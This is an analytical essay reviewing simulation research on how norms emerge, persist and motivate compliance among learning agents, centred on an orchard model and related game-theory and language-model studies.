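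In a group of three, each learner watches two neighbours. The table shows a learner's belief after it has seen each neighbour make five such choices.

| Neighbours complying | Belief if it began at 0.05 | Belief if it began at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| One | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.99 |

One complier out of two is not quite enough to keep the belief steady. Agents that sample comply at a rate about equal to their belief in the norm, so a rise or fall in belief can reinforce itself. If everyone's belief is well above the break-even share, compliance is common enough to raise it further. At a belief of 0.05, almost all the evidence is against the norm, so belief falls and trials become even rarer.

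Suppose that two of the three agents draw the norm for the same 15 steps, and each agent comes to three such apples. The third agent sees the other two avoid six apples, and its belief rises from 0.05 to 0.48. But each of the two compliers sees the other avoid three apples and the third agent steal three, so its belief slips to 0.04. At the next draw, the two compliers will probably drop the norm, while the third is now much more likely to adopt it. If all three had drawn the norm together, each would now have a belief of 0.48 and could either keep the norm or drop it.

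The wolves' problem was easier because they were sure that one of the two sheep was the target, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Agents learning a norm must also consider the possibility that there is no such norm, which they initially treat as 19 times as likely. A rule that is burdensome to follow would rarely succeed if it could spread only through agents trying it out.

### Rules with a head start

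Some rules can spread without trials of their own because they overlap with others on the list. For example, 20 of the 68 candidate rules rule out taking an apple that stands alone on another agent's ground. These are the bans on stepping onto apples, onto foreign ground, and onto apples on foreign ground, plus all 17 bans on taking apples with too few others around them.

An agent that gives every rule a probability of 0.05 has a 64% chance of drawing at least one of these 20. If it then leaves the apple alone, it complies with all 20, whichever it drew. Observers judge each norm separately, so they raise their belief in all of them. With the numbers above, the odds for each norm would typically grow by about 12% per observed choice, even though hardly any two agents are following the same rule. Judging norms separately made the newcomer in an established group accept too many, but in a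 new group it may allow norms that require a sacrifice to get started.

Rules that selfish agents already satisfy have an even simpler advantage. Suppose the permitted apple is closer, so that it is worth 1 and the forbidden apple only 0.6. A selfish agent now takes the permitted apple every time. But the observer expects its neighbours to make many mistakes, and thinks they would take the permitted apple 60% of the time without a norm and 80% of the time with one. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.34, and after 21 choices the observer's belief in it passes 0.95. The observer has mistaken its neighbours' reliable self-interest for obedience to a rule.

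Thresholding agents could also become convinced this way. They can't start the loop by trying out a norm, but they can watch one another act selfishly and come to believe in a norm that requires no sacrifice. Selfish behavior doesn't support belief in norms that require sacrifice, which are the ones that matter most in a social dilemma.

People also seem to favour less demanding rules when they have to reconcile different ones, though probably for another reason. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had 674 pairs of people choose at the same time from six spots in a virtual car park. Partners who picked the same spot paid a high price, and partners who picked different spots of the same colour got a discount. Each person had first learned one of three procedures that earlier players had devised. In one,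 partners used the colour with the best discount and took turns getting the cheaper spot.

When two partners had learned different procedures and could not talk halfway through, they tended to lose the procedures or simplify them. For example, the same person might take the cheapest spot every time. Pairs that could talk kept the complex procedures much better. The simpler versions were easier to follow but less fair. The orchard's agents can never talk, so they resemble the pairs that could not. The parallel is loose, though, because the advantage in these pairs came from simplicity and everyone had already been taught a procedure.

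### The experiment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the loop in 13 runs of 300 steps with three learners: a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian. Each learner drew a new set of norms every 15 steps, or 20 times per run.

Shorter trials let agents try more norms but give observers less evidence of each. They are especially bad for obligations, because an agent that does not draw the same duty again when a trial ends abandons it, even if it is halfway to the river. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used 15 steps here, rather than the 10 they used in another experiment, to make it easier for norms to emerge. That is still shorter than the 20 steps an agent is given to clean the river.

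Some norms reached a probability of at least 0.95 by the end, although many of them benefited no one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked the agents' beliefs in the top five norms over time using two averages. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, rose gradually. The geometric mean, which for three agents is the cube root of the product of their beliefs, rose sharply later on.

The two averages respond differently to a lone doubter. Suppose that two agents hold a belief of 0.9 in a norm and the third is catching up:

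| Third agent's belief | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The geometric mean stays low as long as one agent is nearly certain that the norm doesn't hold, and rises quickly once that agent becomes less certain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan interpret the gradual rise as a period when belief in the norm is growing but not yet shared by every agent, and the sharp rise as the point at which the agents become unanimous.

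That reading is reasonable, but the way they chose the five norms guarantees part of the pattern. Every agent starts at 0.05, so the two averages begin at the same value. If the agents' average belief in a norm ends above 0.95, no agent can be far below the others, so the two averages must also end close together. It is more informative that some norms reached 0.95 at all and that the averages separated along the way, which means the agents disagreed for a time. It is harder to tell how suddenly any one group came to agree, because averaging over several runs can make abrupt changes look gradual.

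One of the most common emergent norms, that egalitarians must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, is difficult to explain. Under the published update rule, agents learn only from what others do. This group had only one egalitarian, so it had no other egalitarian to learn from, and its belief in its own duty should have stayed near 0.05. Even if the other two agents were certain of the duty, the average belief could not have exceeded 0.68.

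Perhaps the agents in this experiment also learned from their own actions, as the Imagined We hunters did, or perhaps the count includes norms that only some of the agents accepted. The paper does not settle this. It matters because an agent that learns from its own actions can become convinced of a rule by trying it out. If these agents learned that way, the loop would be easier to start, but a high belief would be weaker evidence that they had persuaded one another.

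### Influence or common evidence?

A more basic doubt is whether the experiment shows the learners influencing one another, since they might agree only because they are alike and see similar evidence. All three have the same prior, list of norms and method of updating, and they live in the same orchard. Any two of them both watch the third, so half of the actions that each learns from are the same. The other half come from agents that want the same apples and plan in the same way.

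Such learners might come to agree even if their beliefs never affected what they did. In the example with the closer apple, all three would end up above 0.95 by watching selfish behaviour. They would disagree for a while, because each would see slightly different choices at different times, until the last one also became confident. The arithmetic and geometric means would look much as they do in the experiment.

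The norms that emerged give this doubt some support. The frequencies that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan list make sense only as shares of the 13 runs, which means the most common norms emerged in 8 of them. If chance trials decided the outcome, different groups should usually settle on different norms, just as the wolves were equally likely to settle on either sheep. But the same few norms out of 68 kept emerging, so something about the orchard or the list probably favours them. It could be self-interest or the overlap between rules, and only the overlap needs anyone to comply.

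A control group could separate the two explanations. Its three agents would watch one another and update their beliefs exactly as before, but would always act as if there were no norms. If the same norms still reached 0.95 as often and as quickly, trial compliance would contribute nothing to the agreement. If some norms reached 0.95 only when agents acted on their beliefs, that would be good evidence for the loop, especially if those norms disadvantaged the complier. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report no such control.

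It would also help to measure what the agents do, because the results on emergence in the orchard cover only their beliefs. In a naming game, where players try to settle on one word for an object, agreement is visible in the words they use. In the orchard, a direct test would count how often agents pass up an apple they would otherwise have taken, and check whether this becomes more common as their belief in the norm rises.

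Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) come closer to this kind of test in *Behavior is Not Enough*, an experiment with language models. They argue that convergence alone doesn't show its cause, since shared expectations, strategy and imitation can all lead to the same behaviour, so they removed possible causes one at a time. In each run, 12 agents in groups of four played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and the group split it equally. After every round, each agent privately reported how much it thought people typically gave and how much it thought was socially acceptable.

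The agents' expectations converged even when they could neither discuss the game nor choose their partners. The standard deviation of what they thought was typical fell from 0.74 in the first three rounds to 0.32 in the last three. With discussion, it fell further, from 0.85 to 0.10. If the orchard is similar, some of its agreement would have appeared without any trial compliance. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these agents' expectations could always influence their choices. The researchers even fed each agent's reports back to it before its next decision.

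Muralidharan and colleagues also tested whether agents' beliefs affected their behaviour. An agent raised its next contribution by about 0.21 points for every point its last one fell below what it considered acceptable. Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation, since an unusually low contribution is likely to be followed by a higher one whatever the agent believes. The effect also varied widely among the four language models, all small and old by current standards. It was 0.66 for Mistral and close to zero for GPT-4o-mini, which often reported no view about what was acceptable.

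The orchard experiment is small as well. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan chose 13 runs because that was enough to detect a large effect, but they report no comparison that could show an effect on emergence. They tried one group size, one orchard and one prior, which all the agents shared. The experiment therefore does not test whether agents that start with different ideas about the norms would also come to agree.

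Testing larger groups would help distinguish the two explanations. In a group of three, a learner's two neighbours both try a costly norm that gets no help from overlapping rules in one draw out of 400. In a group of 11, at least six of the ten neighbours would have to try it at once to exceed the break-even share, which has a chance of less than 3 in a million. If agreement depends on lucky trials, it should therefore become much rarer as groups grow, whereas if it comes from watching selfish behaviour, it should arrive sooner because each learner would have more neighbours to watch.

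## Which norms emerge, whether they help and whether they last

Few of the norms that the three learners in the orchard came to share would help them much. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan list the ten that emerged most often in their 13 runs. The percentages they give for how often each norm emerged are 100 times too small, so "0.61%" should be about 61%, or 8 runs. The table below gives the number of runs instead.

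| Emergent norm | Runs out of 13 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 | None while the river stays cleaner, harmful otherwise |
| Don't move when the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 | The same |
| Egalitarians clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty | 8 | Helps everyone |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 | A small nuisance |
| Don't take an apple with no other apples around it | 5 | Might help a patch recover |
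| Don't step onto foreign ground | 4 | Longer routes, fewer apples within reach |
| Don't take apples from foreign ground | 4 | Divides the apples by territory |
| Don't take an apple with no other apples around it (repeat) | 4 | Might help a patch recover |
| Don't move while facing west | 4 | A small nuisance |
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty (repeat) | 3 | As in the first row |

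Two rules appear twice with different counts, so the table probably contains misprints. The second lone-apple rule may be the version that applies only on foreign ground, which is also among the 68 candidates. The ten rows add up to 54 cases, or about four norms per run.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call many of the emergent norms "silly", meaning that their content brings no direct benefit to anyone. The bans on facing east or west while moving clearly fit this description. The territory rules are harder to classify because they don't increase the number of apples but do determine who gets which ones.

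Only the cleaning rule is clearly useful, and under it one agent does all the cleaning, because each group had only one egalitarian. None of the 15 candidate rules about payment is on the list, so the other two agents may have got clean water without paying for it. The cleaning rule is the only obligation on the list, although 37 of the 68 candidates are obligations.

The bans on moving near a dirty river could do real damage. Suppose the river passes 55% and the egalitarian is one step too far away to clean it. If it takes that step, it loses 1 point for breaking the ban, and cleaning the river on the next step is worth only 0.9 after discounting. An agent that follows both rules therefore stays where it is while the river gets dirtier. At least three of the 13 groups must have held both the cleaning duty and the 60% ban, because each emerged in eight runs. The ban's effect stays hidden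 as long as the egalitarian cleans on time.

### Why useless rules stay in place

An agent's violation cost depends on whether it believes in a norm, not on what the norm achieves. The agents never revise their beliefs based on how many apples the group eats, so a group could go hungry under a norm without becoming less sure of it.

Rules that demand a larger sacrifice even have a slight advantage once agents follow them, because the sacrifice is stronger evidence that a rule exists. An occasional lapse does little to weaken a norm. Suppose all three agents give the ban on taking apples from foreign ground a probability of 0.95, and one of them happens not to draw the ban from its beliefs for 15 steps. If that agent and one of the others each meet five forbidden apples in that time, the third agent sees five thefts and five avoidances. Its belief in the ban falls only to 0.94, so it will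 probably keep complying.

Punishment has the same weakness, since Wynn and colleagues note that a group can use enforcement to stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. In the orchard, a penalty inside each agent's own reward replaces the group's penalty, and it too works regardless of what the rule is.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow. Whether that happens depends on what the agents are trying to achieve. An agent that dropped every rule that left it with fewer apples would soon drop both the ban on facing east and the duty to clean. To drop only the ban, it would have to care about the group's harvest or expect the others to stop cooperating if it stopped cleaning.

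Learning agents may copy useless habits even when doing so hurts their performance. Wynn and colleagues gave some group members wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, and limited language-model newcomers to 200 words so that copying these habits would put them at a disadvantage. The newcomers still copied them, which left too little room to answer and to follow the norm that the group did enforce. For the model that had been best at learning norms, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

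### A possible use for silly norms

People may still learn something about their group from a rule that achieves nothing by itself. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, which does nothing for the feathers. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

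Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why groups might keep such rules. In each round, an outsider can break a rule at one member's expense while another member watches. Some members are punishers, and the outsider complies only if the onlooker is one of them. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when it does not. If the rule is silly, the potential victim's score does not change, but everyone still learns whether the onlooker is a punisher. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

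Silly rules let members learn, at little risk, how well the group would protect them. When nine in ten interactions involve a silly rule, a member observes about ten onlookers for every interaction in which it has something to lose.

The researchers tested this on groups of 100 agents. In one experiment, 60% of the agents were punishers, but the members had become unsure of that. About three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. In another experiment, the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the better outcome because membership no longer benefited the agents.

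Extra rules stop helping when members already know what the group is like. Punishers lose a little reward in every interaction to show that they are punishers, so extra rules then only add to their losses. As this loss rose, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often than groups with few.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model may show how such auxiliary norms arise, as they suggest, but the orchard's agents could not get this benefit from the norms. Each agent updates its belief in every norm separately, so an agent that sees a neighbour obey the ban on facing east learns nothing about whether the neighbour will clean the river. To make that inference, it would also need a belief about how rule-abiding the group is in general. The argument also concerns groups held together by punishers, as does the related finding in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable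 enforcement* (2020).

### Norms that most people dislike

Bicchieri and Fukui (1999), in *The Great Illusion*, argue that a norm does not necessarily serve a purpose just because it has lasted for generations. Their examples include revenge, discrimination, bribery and the reciprocity that the Ik avoided by mending their roofs at night. These norms persist even though many of the people who live under them dislike them.

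Mistaken beliefs about other people can sustain such a norm. Neill (2005) explains in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* that Bicchieri and Fukui's model assumes people want to do whatever the majority prefers but have to infer that preference from what others do. If the first few people to act happen to have unusual tastes, the next ones copy them, and later arrivals see what looks like overwhelming support.

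Merdes (2017), in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, describes a later version by Bicchieri with two kinds of people. Trendsetters act first and follow their own preferences. Conformists then do what most of the trendsetters did. Suppose 60% of the population would rather keep the street clean and 40% would rather litter. With three trendsetters, there is a 35% chance that at least two of them litter, in which case all the conformists litter too. With 11 trendsetters, the chance that most of them litter is still about 25%.

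People do misjudge one another in this way. Merdes cites studies in which American prison guards underestimated how liberal their colleagues were, and students overestimated how much their peers approved of heavy drinking. Neill showed that most of a population can end up doing what they dislike even if each person's tendency to conform is fairly weak. His agents naively assume that everyone chooses what they prefer. The learners in the orchard similarly mistake one another's trial compliance for knowledge of the rules.

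Norms that rest on such mistakes should weaken when people learn the truth. Merdes expects an unpopular norm without strong sanctions to be fragile once people can communicate. In *‘Everybody’s doing it’*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025) tested experimentally whether bad norms survive even when people know what others prefer, because nobody wants to be the only one to change, or whether they depend on people not knowing. The results clearly supported the second explanation.

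Information about preferences would not remove the useless norms in the orchard. The agents there have no private opinions of the norms that others could misjudge, and each already assumes that everyone likes apples. Once all of them comply with the ban on facing east, each is also right to believe that the others comply. The orchard's useless norms therefore resemble the first kind of bad norm in the experiment more than the second.

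*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, a more recent paper by Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), models people whose private attitudes shift towards whichever of two norms has the higher payoff. In the orchard model, by contrast, missing apples never leads an agent to question a rule. The people in the newer model may be slower to update their beliefs about what others think, so they can underestimate support for a change even if everyone is honest.

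### What good norms achieve

To find out what better norms could do, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan chose the norms themselves. They put one learner in each group with three experienced agents. In some groups the experienced agents followed all five norms from the earlier learning experiment, and in others they followed none, so the two kinds of group could be compared.

The groups with norms collected more total reward, and their total rose steadily throughout the run. In the groups without norms, more and more apple fields dried out to the point where apples were unlikely to grow back, while the share of dried-out fields stayed low in the groups with norms.

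Cleaning the river seems to account for much of this. Once the agents met their cleaning duties, more apples grew and everyone had more to eat. Bans on taking apples from sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because the apples agents left unpicked cancelled out the gain from faster regrowth.

These results show that the orchard's agents can benefit from norms, but the comparison favors norms because the alternative was a group of short-sighted agents with no rules. The researchers also selected the norms with cooperation in mind, so the gains are weak evidence about the norms that groups reach by themselves. Finally, total reward can rise while one agent does badly. For example, a cleaner that the farmer never managed to pay could be worse off than before.

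### When newcomers replace the old

To last, a norm also has to outlive the agents that hold it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents, two in each of three roles, and describe each pair as parent and child. Three agents knew the norms at the start. When an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a new one with the same appearance replaced it and began by giving every norm a probability of 0.05.

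The researchers staggered the agents' ages so that they did not all die at once. One agent died about every eight steps when the lifespan was 50 steps, and every 100 steps when it was 600. Each run lasted three generational cycles, by the researchers' count.

The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Each newcomer could watch five others, all subject to the same ban. In the earlier example, an observer needed to see 13 avoided apples, an average of fewer than three from each of five neighbours.

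Obligations did much worse. The groups forgot every obligation they had started with, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, because the newcomer in their earlier experiment had learned most of its obligations within 300 steps. Obligations were hard to pass on partly because they depended on an agent's role. A young cleaner could learn the cleaner's obligation only by watching the one other cleaner, so it had nobody to learn from if that agent neglected the river.

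The way agents handled uncertainty probably made things worse. As in the emergence experiment, an agent abandoned a duty if its next draw didn't include it, and here it drew every ten steps instead of every 15. An agent may therefore have to draw a duty with a 20-step deadline two or three times in a row to fulfil it. Prohibitions don't have this problem, because an agent complies with one for as long as it is in the current draw.

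| Belief in the norm | Share of time an agent follows a prohibition | Chance of finishing a duty that needs two draws | Chance of finishing a duty that needs three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 4% | 1% |

A small loss of confidence thus causes a much larger loss of visible compliance when the norm is a duty. Observers then see more failures and lose confidence themselves. One way to test this explanation is to let agents finish any duty they have begun before they draw again. If duties still died out, the shortage of agents to learn from would be the more likely cause.

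Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that some norms may be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few deviants could not displace them. Their experiment is weaker evidence than this claim needs, because the newcomers didn't know the norms but were ready to follow whatever they learned, and none was a determined rule-breaker.

Turnover also seems to favour less useful norms. Cleaning the river helped the group most, but it is the kind of norm that the agents forgot. Although the experiment did not include silly norms, a ban on moving while facing east might well outlast the duty to clean, because agents move all the time and newcomers would have many chances to notice the pattern.

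### Testing the rules and judging them

Perhaps agents could discard bad norms by testing them in practice. Li and colleagues considered silly norms unacceptable in a clinic, so in the medical version of the model they had agents run such tests every 100 steps. They suspected that silly norms spread through small clusters of agents that reinforce one another's beliefs, like echo chambers.

The task was easier than the orchard's because each run had only eight candidate norms: the two real protocols and six decoys. Even so, the tests were imprecise at first. After one agent broke the rule about attending teaching sessions, its belief in both that rule and two decoys jumped. The real rule took about 2,000 steps to stand out.

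The clinic's built-in rewards also steered the tests towards the norms the designers had chosen. In the orchard, an agent that tried cleaning the river for a while and counted its own apples would probably conclude, wrongly, that cleaning was a bad idea, because the benefits arrive later and go to everyone.

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, raise a more basic objection to several works, including Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's. Agents can learn what a group's members do by watching them, but the fact that members do something does not mean they ought to do it (the is-ought problem). If a group treats some of its members badly, agents that learn from its behaviour may carry on the mistreatment.

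The objection applies to the orchard. Many of its candidate duties depend on what an agent looks like, and the learning process does not distinguish a fair division of labour from an unfair one. A newcomer that saw one type of agent do all the cleaning would learn that this type must clean.

Woodgate and colleagues instead give each agent a moral principle from the philosopher John Rawls, that whoever is worst off should have priority. Their four simulated agents gather berries, which some can reach more easily than others, and can throw berries to one another. An agent gives itself a bonus of 0.4 when it improves the position of the worst-off agent, and a penalty of 0.4 when it could have done so but did not. Groups of these agents survived longer, shared more equally and had higher total welfare than groups without the principle.

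This does not derive an "ought" from observation either, because the designers chose the principle, and someone who preferred a different theory of fairness would have chosen another. The agents also need to know how well everyone is doing, which is much easier with four agents in a simulation than in a real community.

The objection is less convincing as a criticism of how agents learn norms. An agent can correctly infer that a group has a rule without approving of the rule, just as an anthropologist can. The trouble is the next step, where Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents automatically want to obey any rule they infer.

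An agent could instead treat a learned rule as a default that it sometimes has to reconsider. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes rules as stored results of a longer process, such as imagining what the people affected would agree to, or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles, for example, may serve no purpose once the emergency is over. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan similarly favour agents that follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules when the effort is worthwhile.

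In the orchard, an agent could ask what would happen if everyone stood still beside a filthy river, and see that nobody would ever clean it. That answer would support the duty to clean, even though agents that clean collect fewer apples. But to work it out, an agent would have to look much further ahead than 20 steps.

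## Why an agent would comply

In the orchard, an agent's reason to keep a rule it has inferred is the violation cost in its own reward. An agent that maximised this reward would comply with a norm ν when:

P(ν) × C(ν) > G

P(ν) is the agent's belief in the norm, and C(ν) is the norm's violation cost. G, the gain from breaking the norm, is the value of the best action that breaks it minus the value of the best action that doesn't.

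### What the orchard's numbers imply

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set the reward for an apple at 1 and the cost of breaking a prohibition at 1 too. Suppose an agent stands beside a forbidden apple and could walk to a permitted one instead, but has time for only one of them. Future rewards shrink by a tenth with every step, so the gain from taking the forbidden apple depends on how far away the other one is. (The table leaves out the small cost of moving.)

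| Extra steps to the permitted apple | Gain from breaking the ban | Belief needed if a violation costs 1 | Belief needed if a violation costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| No permitted apple | 1.00 | 1.00 (a tie) | 0.50 |

In the last row, even complete certainty only cancels the gain, so the agent is indifferent between taking the apple and doing nothing, unless standing still spares it the 0.01 penalty for moving. For such cases, Gintis assumes only that people obey a norm when they lose nothing by obeying, provided the signal that coordinates them carries perfect information. The orchard's agents have no such motive to break the tie, so their compliance depends heavily on having something else to do.

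The condition is harder to meet when the agent can take both apples, because then it gives up little by stopping for the forbidden one and the gain is close to 1.

The simulated agents never make this calculation. They treat a norm they have sampled as certain, so their condition for complying is C(ν) > G. This matters most in a group of novices, where every belief starts at 0.05. If novices weighed each norm by that belief, they would give up at most 0.05 points to follow it, which is less than the gain in any row of the table. Besides letting agents explore, sampling therefore gives them the full motive to follow a rule that they think is probably not in force.

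There is an exception, because the costs of violating several rules add up. Taking a lone apple from another agent's ground breaks 20 of the 68 candidate rules. At a belief of 0.05 in each, the expected cost is 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1, which equals the value of the apple. Novices that weighed their beliefs would all leave such apples alone from the first step whenever they had a better option.

Raising the violation cost enough to make a novice comply would also discourage ordinary movement. For a novice to give up 0.4 points for a single norm, the cost would have to be above 8. But the candidate norms include bans on moving while facing north, east, south and west, so every step would break one of them. At a cost of 8, each step would have an expected loss of 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 points, and an apple three steps away would no longer be worth the walk.

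The condition doesn't apply to duties, because the agents never weigh them against apples. Suppose a trip to clean the river takes 12 steps and the cleaner could have eaten an apple every four. It gives up about three apples, far more than a violation cost of 1 would offset. The agents follow the norm that helped the orchard most because the program gives it a fixed priority. Their compliance is therefore little evidence of whether agents that could weigh cleaning against eating would choose to clean.

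### Where a motive can enter a decision

An agent has an intrinsic motive to comply with a norm if it values compliance itself, and an extrinsic motive if it values something that compliance brings, such as company at dinner or avoiding a fine. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that norms can emerge without enforcement as long as agents have enough motivation of either kind. The agents in their experiments have only an intrinsic motive.

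*A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) places rival explanations of human compliance within reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn which actions bring reward, and sorts them by which variable in a decision a norm changes. A norm might change what a person expects to happen after an action, or how much she values the result. It might also work through habit, where she repeats actions that were rewarded before without thinking about their consequences.

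Habit is the hardest of these to test. Some experiments hurry people into a decision, on the theory that haste makes them fall back on habit, and find that they cooperate more. Morris and Cushman warn that an ideal experiment would also vary whether a norm is present, and that researchers often haven't done this. Without that comparison, the results could also mean that hurry makes people kinder, whether or not there is a norm.

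A useful way to test any motive for complying is to consider a free rider, an agent that learns norms and plans like the others but has a violation cost of zero. Knowing the norms even helps this agent, because once it has worked out that nobody takes apples from foreign ground, it knows where to find apples that the others have left.

### Building the motive in

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan mostly set aside motivation in norm learning because they think it matters less for machines, which designers can often build to want to comply. They add that sanctions become important when nobody controls the other agents' motivations. If each agent in an orchard had a different owner, an owner who set their agent's violation cost to zero would get more apples.

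Li, Britvan and Tomasello's *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021) is cited for intrinsic motivation in people. As its title indicates, the study compares how much children conform to norms and to preferences. We can't tell from that comparison alone how much a child would give up to follow a norm.

*Social norms and cooperation*, a 2017 game theory paper, shows that a built-in preference for complying with norms can produce some cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that players face only once. If the preference is strong enough, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, even without communication or sanctions.

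In the river example, leaving the river dirty always earns an agent 1 point more than cleaning it, so G = 1. An agent with a violation cost of 2 cleans if its belief in the norm is above 0.5. Suppose its belief matches the share of others who clean. Then it cleans when more than half of them do and stops when fewer than half do. The group can settle with everyone cleaning or with no one cleaning, as in Bicchieri's account of social norms.

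Such a preference can support many outcomes besides the good one. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) adds evolving beliefs and preferences about norms to the prisoner's dilemma and to the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma. This increases the number of stable equilibria, which produce different kinds of society.

### Gaining by matching others

Agents can follow some norms without a built-in motive to comply. Suppose A chooses between the two restaurants by trial and error, tracking the average reward from each. If B goes to Luigi's 60% of the time, A's reward averages 0.6 at Luigi's and 0.4 at Fabio's. A learns to prefer Luigi's, which makes Luigi's better for B as well, and going there soon becomes their convention. Neither agent needs a built-in penalty for violations or a belief about rules, so even a free rider complies.

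The same agent would never learn to clean the river, because leaving it dirty brings more reward whatever the other agent does. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* reports this outcome in two simulated dilemmas about maintaining a settlement and sharing a pasture, where purely selfish learners never took on critical but unrewarded roles.

In dilemmas between these two cases, matching others helps to some extent. *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019) models norms as superstitions about natural events. The events have no inherent meaning, but a person can treat them as instructions for how to act and use them to predict what others will do. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), Morsky says these made-up beliefs "become real because everybody actually follows them".

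*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates the theory for Markov games. A norm prescribes what the agent should do after each signal and describes what the other agent will do. An agent follows the norm only if the prescription is its best response, given the description. Otherwise it drops the norm and uses the best strategy it has without signals. Believing in a norm therefore motivates an agent only through what the norm implies about others. Agents would not follow the orchard's ban on moving while facing east under this rule, since nobody gains by facing the same way as everyone else.

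Puelma Touzel sorts social dilemmas by two temptations, greed and fear. Greed is present if exploiting a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with it, and fear is present if being exploited is worse than both agents exploiting each other. He analyses only the game of chicken in full, but the last column for the other two games follows from their definitions.

| Game | Greed | Fear | Can self-interest alone sustain a norm of cooperation? |
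|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Yes, if each expects the other to cooperate |
| Chicken | Yes | No | Partly |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No |

"Partly" has an exact meaning in chicken. Aumann's two drivers get 6 each if both give way and 0 each if they crash. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The device never tells both to go, but it now tells both to give way in a share b of cases. In the rest, it tells one to go and the other to give way.

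Raising b, the chance that both drivers are told to give way, increases the average payoff but also makes disobedience safer. When a driver is told to give way, the probability that the other driver has the same instruction is 2b / (1 + b). If b is one half, this probability is two-thirds, so giving way pays 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 and going pays the same, 7 × 2/3 = 4.67. At any higher b, a selfish driver goes, so the norm can have both drivers give way at most half the time. If the reward for exploiting rises from 7 to 8, this limit falls to a third, and at 9 it falls to a quarter. Even then, following the signal pays more than the best the drivers can do without one.

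Such a norm can also spread without punishment. Puelma Touzel simulates a population whose members meet in pairs, compare what they have earned under their norms, and adopt the more successful norm. When b is fairly high, the population ends up following the signal from nearly every starting mix of norms. When b is lower, it ends up doing the opposite of the signal from a sizeable share of starting mixes. A norm of always going never lasts.

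Whether a free rider would clean the river therefore depends on how bad a dirty river is. Suppose that no apples grow when nobody cleans, so both agents get 0 instead of 1, and that a lone cleaner still harvests 1. The river is now a game of chicken. If the rule is that the egalitarian cleans, the egalitarian expects the other agent to do nothing, and it cleans even with no violation cost because it prefers 1 to 0. This arrangement is stable but very unequal, since the other agent collects 4.

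The orchard's agents are probably too short-sighted to keep its rules out of self-interest, but agents with more foresight might keep some of them for that reason. Each cleaner would have to know that nobody else would clean in its place.

### Not wanting to let a partner down

People often continue a shared task out of a sense of obligation, even after they lose interest in it. Michael and Tummolini (2025), in *Intrinsically motivated norm compliance and the sense of obligation*, ask why this sense motivates people when there are no external incentives. They combine a theory of basic psychological needs with research on learning agents that generate some of their own rewards.

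In *I Know I Should*, a set of symposium papers by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, Michael, Tummolini and their co-workers explain how a sense of commitment arises. To coordinate, partners have to adapt to what each expects the other to do. This makes the expectations obvious to both, and each becomes motivated to meet them to avoid disappointing the other. They say a range of experiments supports the idea that acting together is enough to create a sense of commitment. In their view, this sense keeps joint action going even when the partners' interests are not perfectly aligned, and it is the basis on which social norms form.

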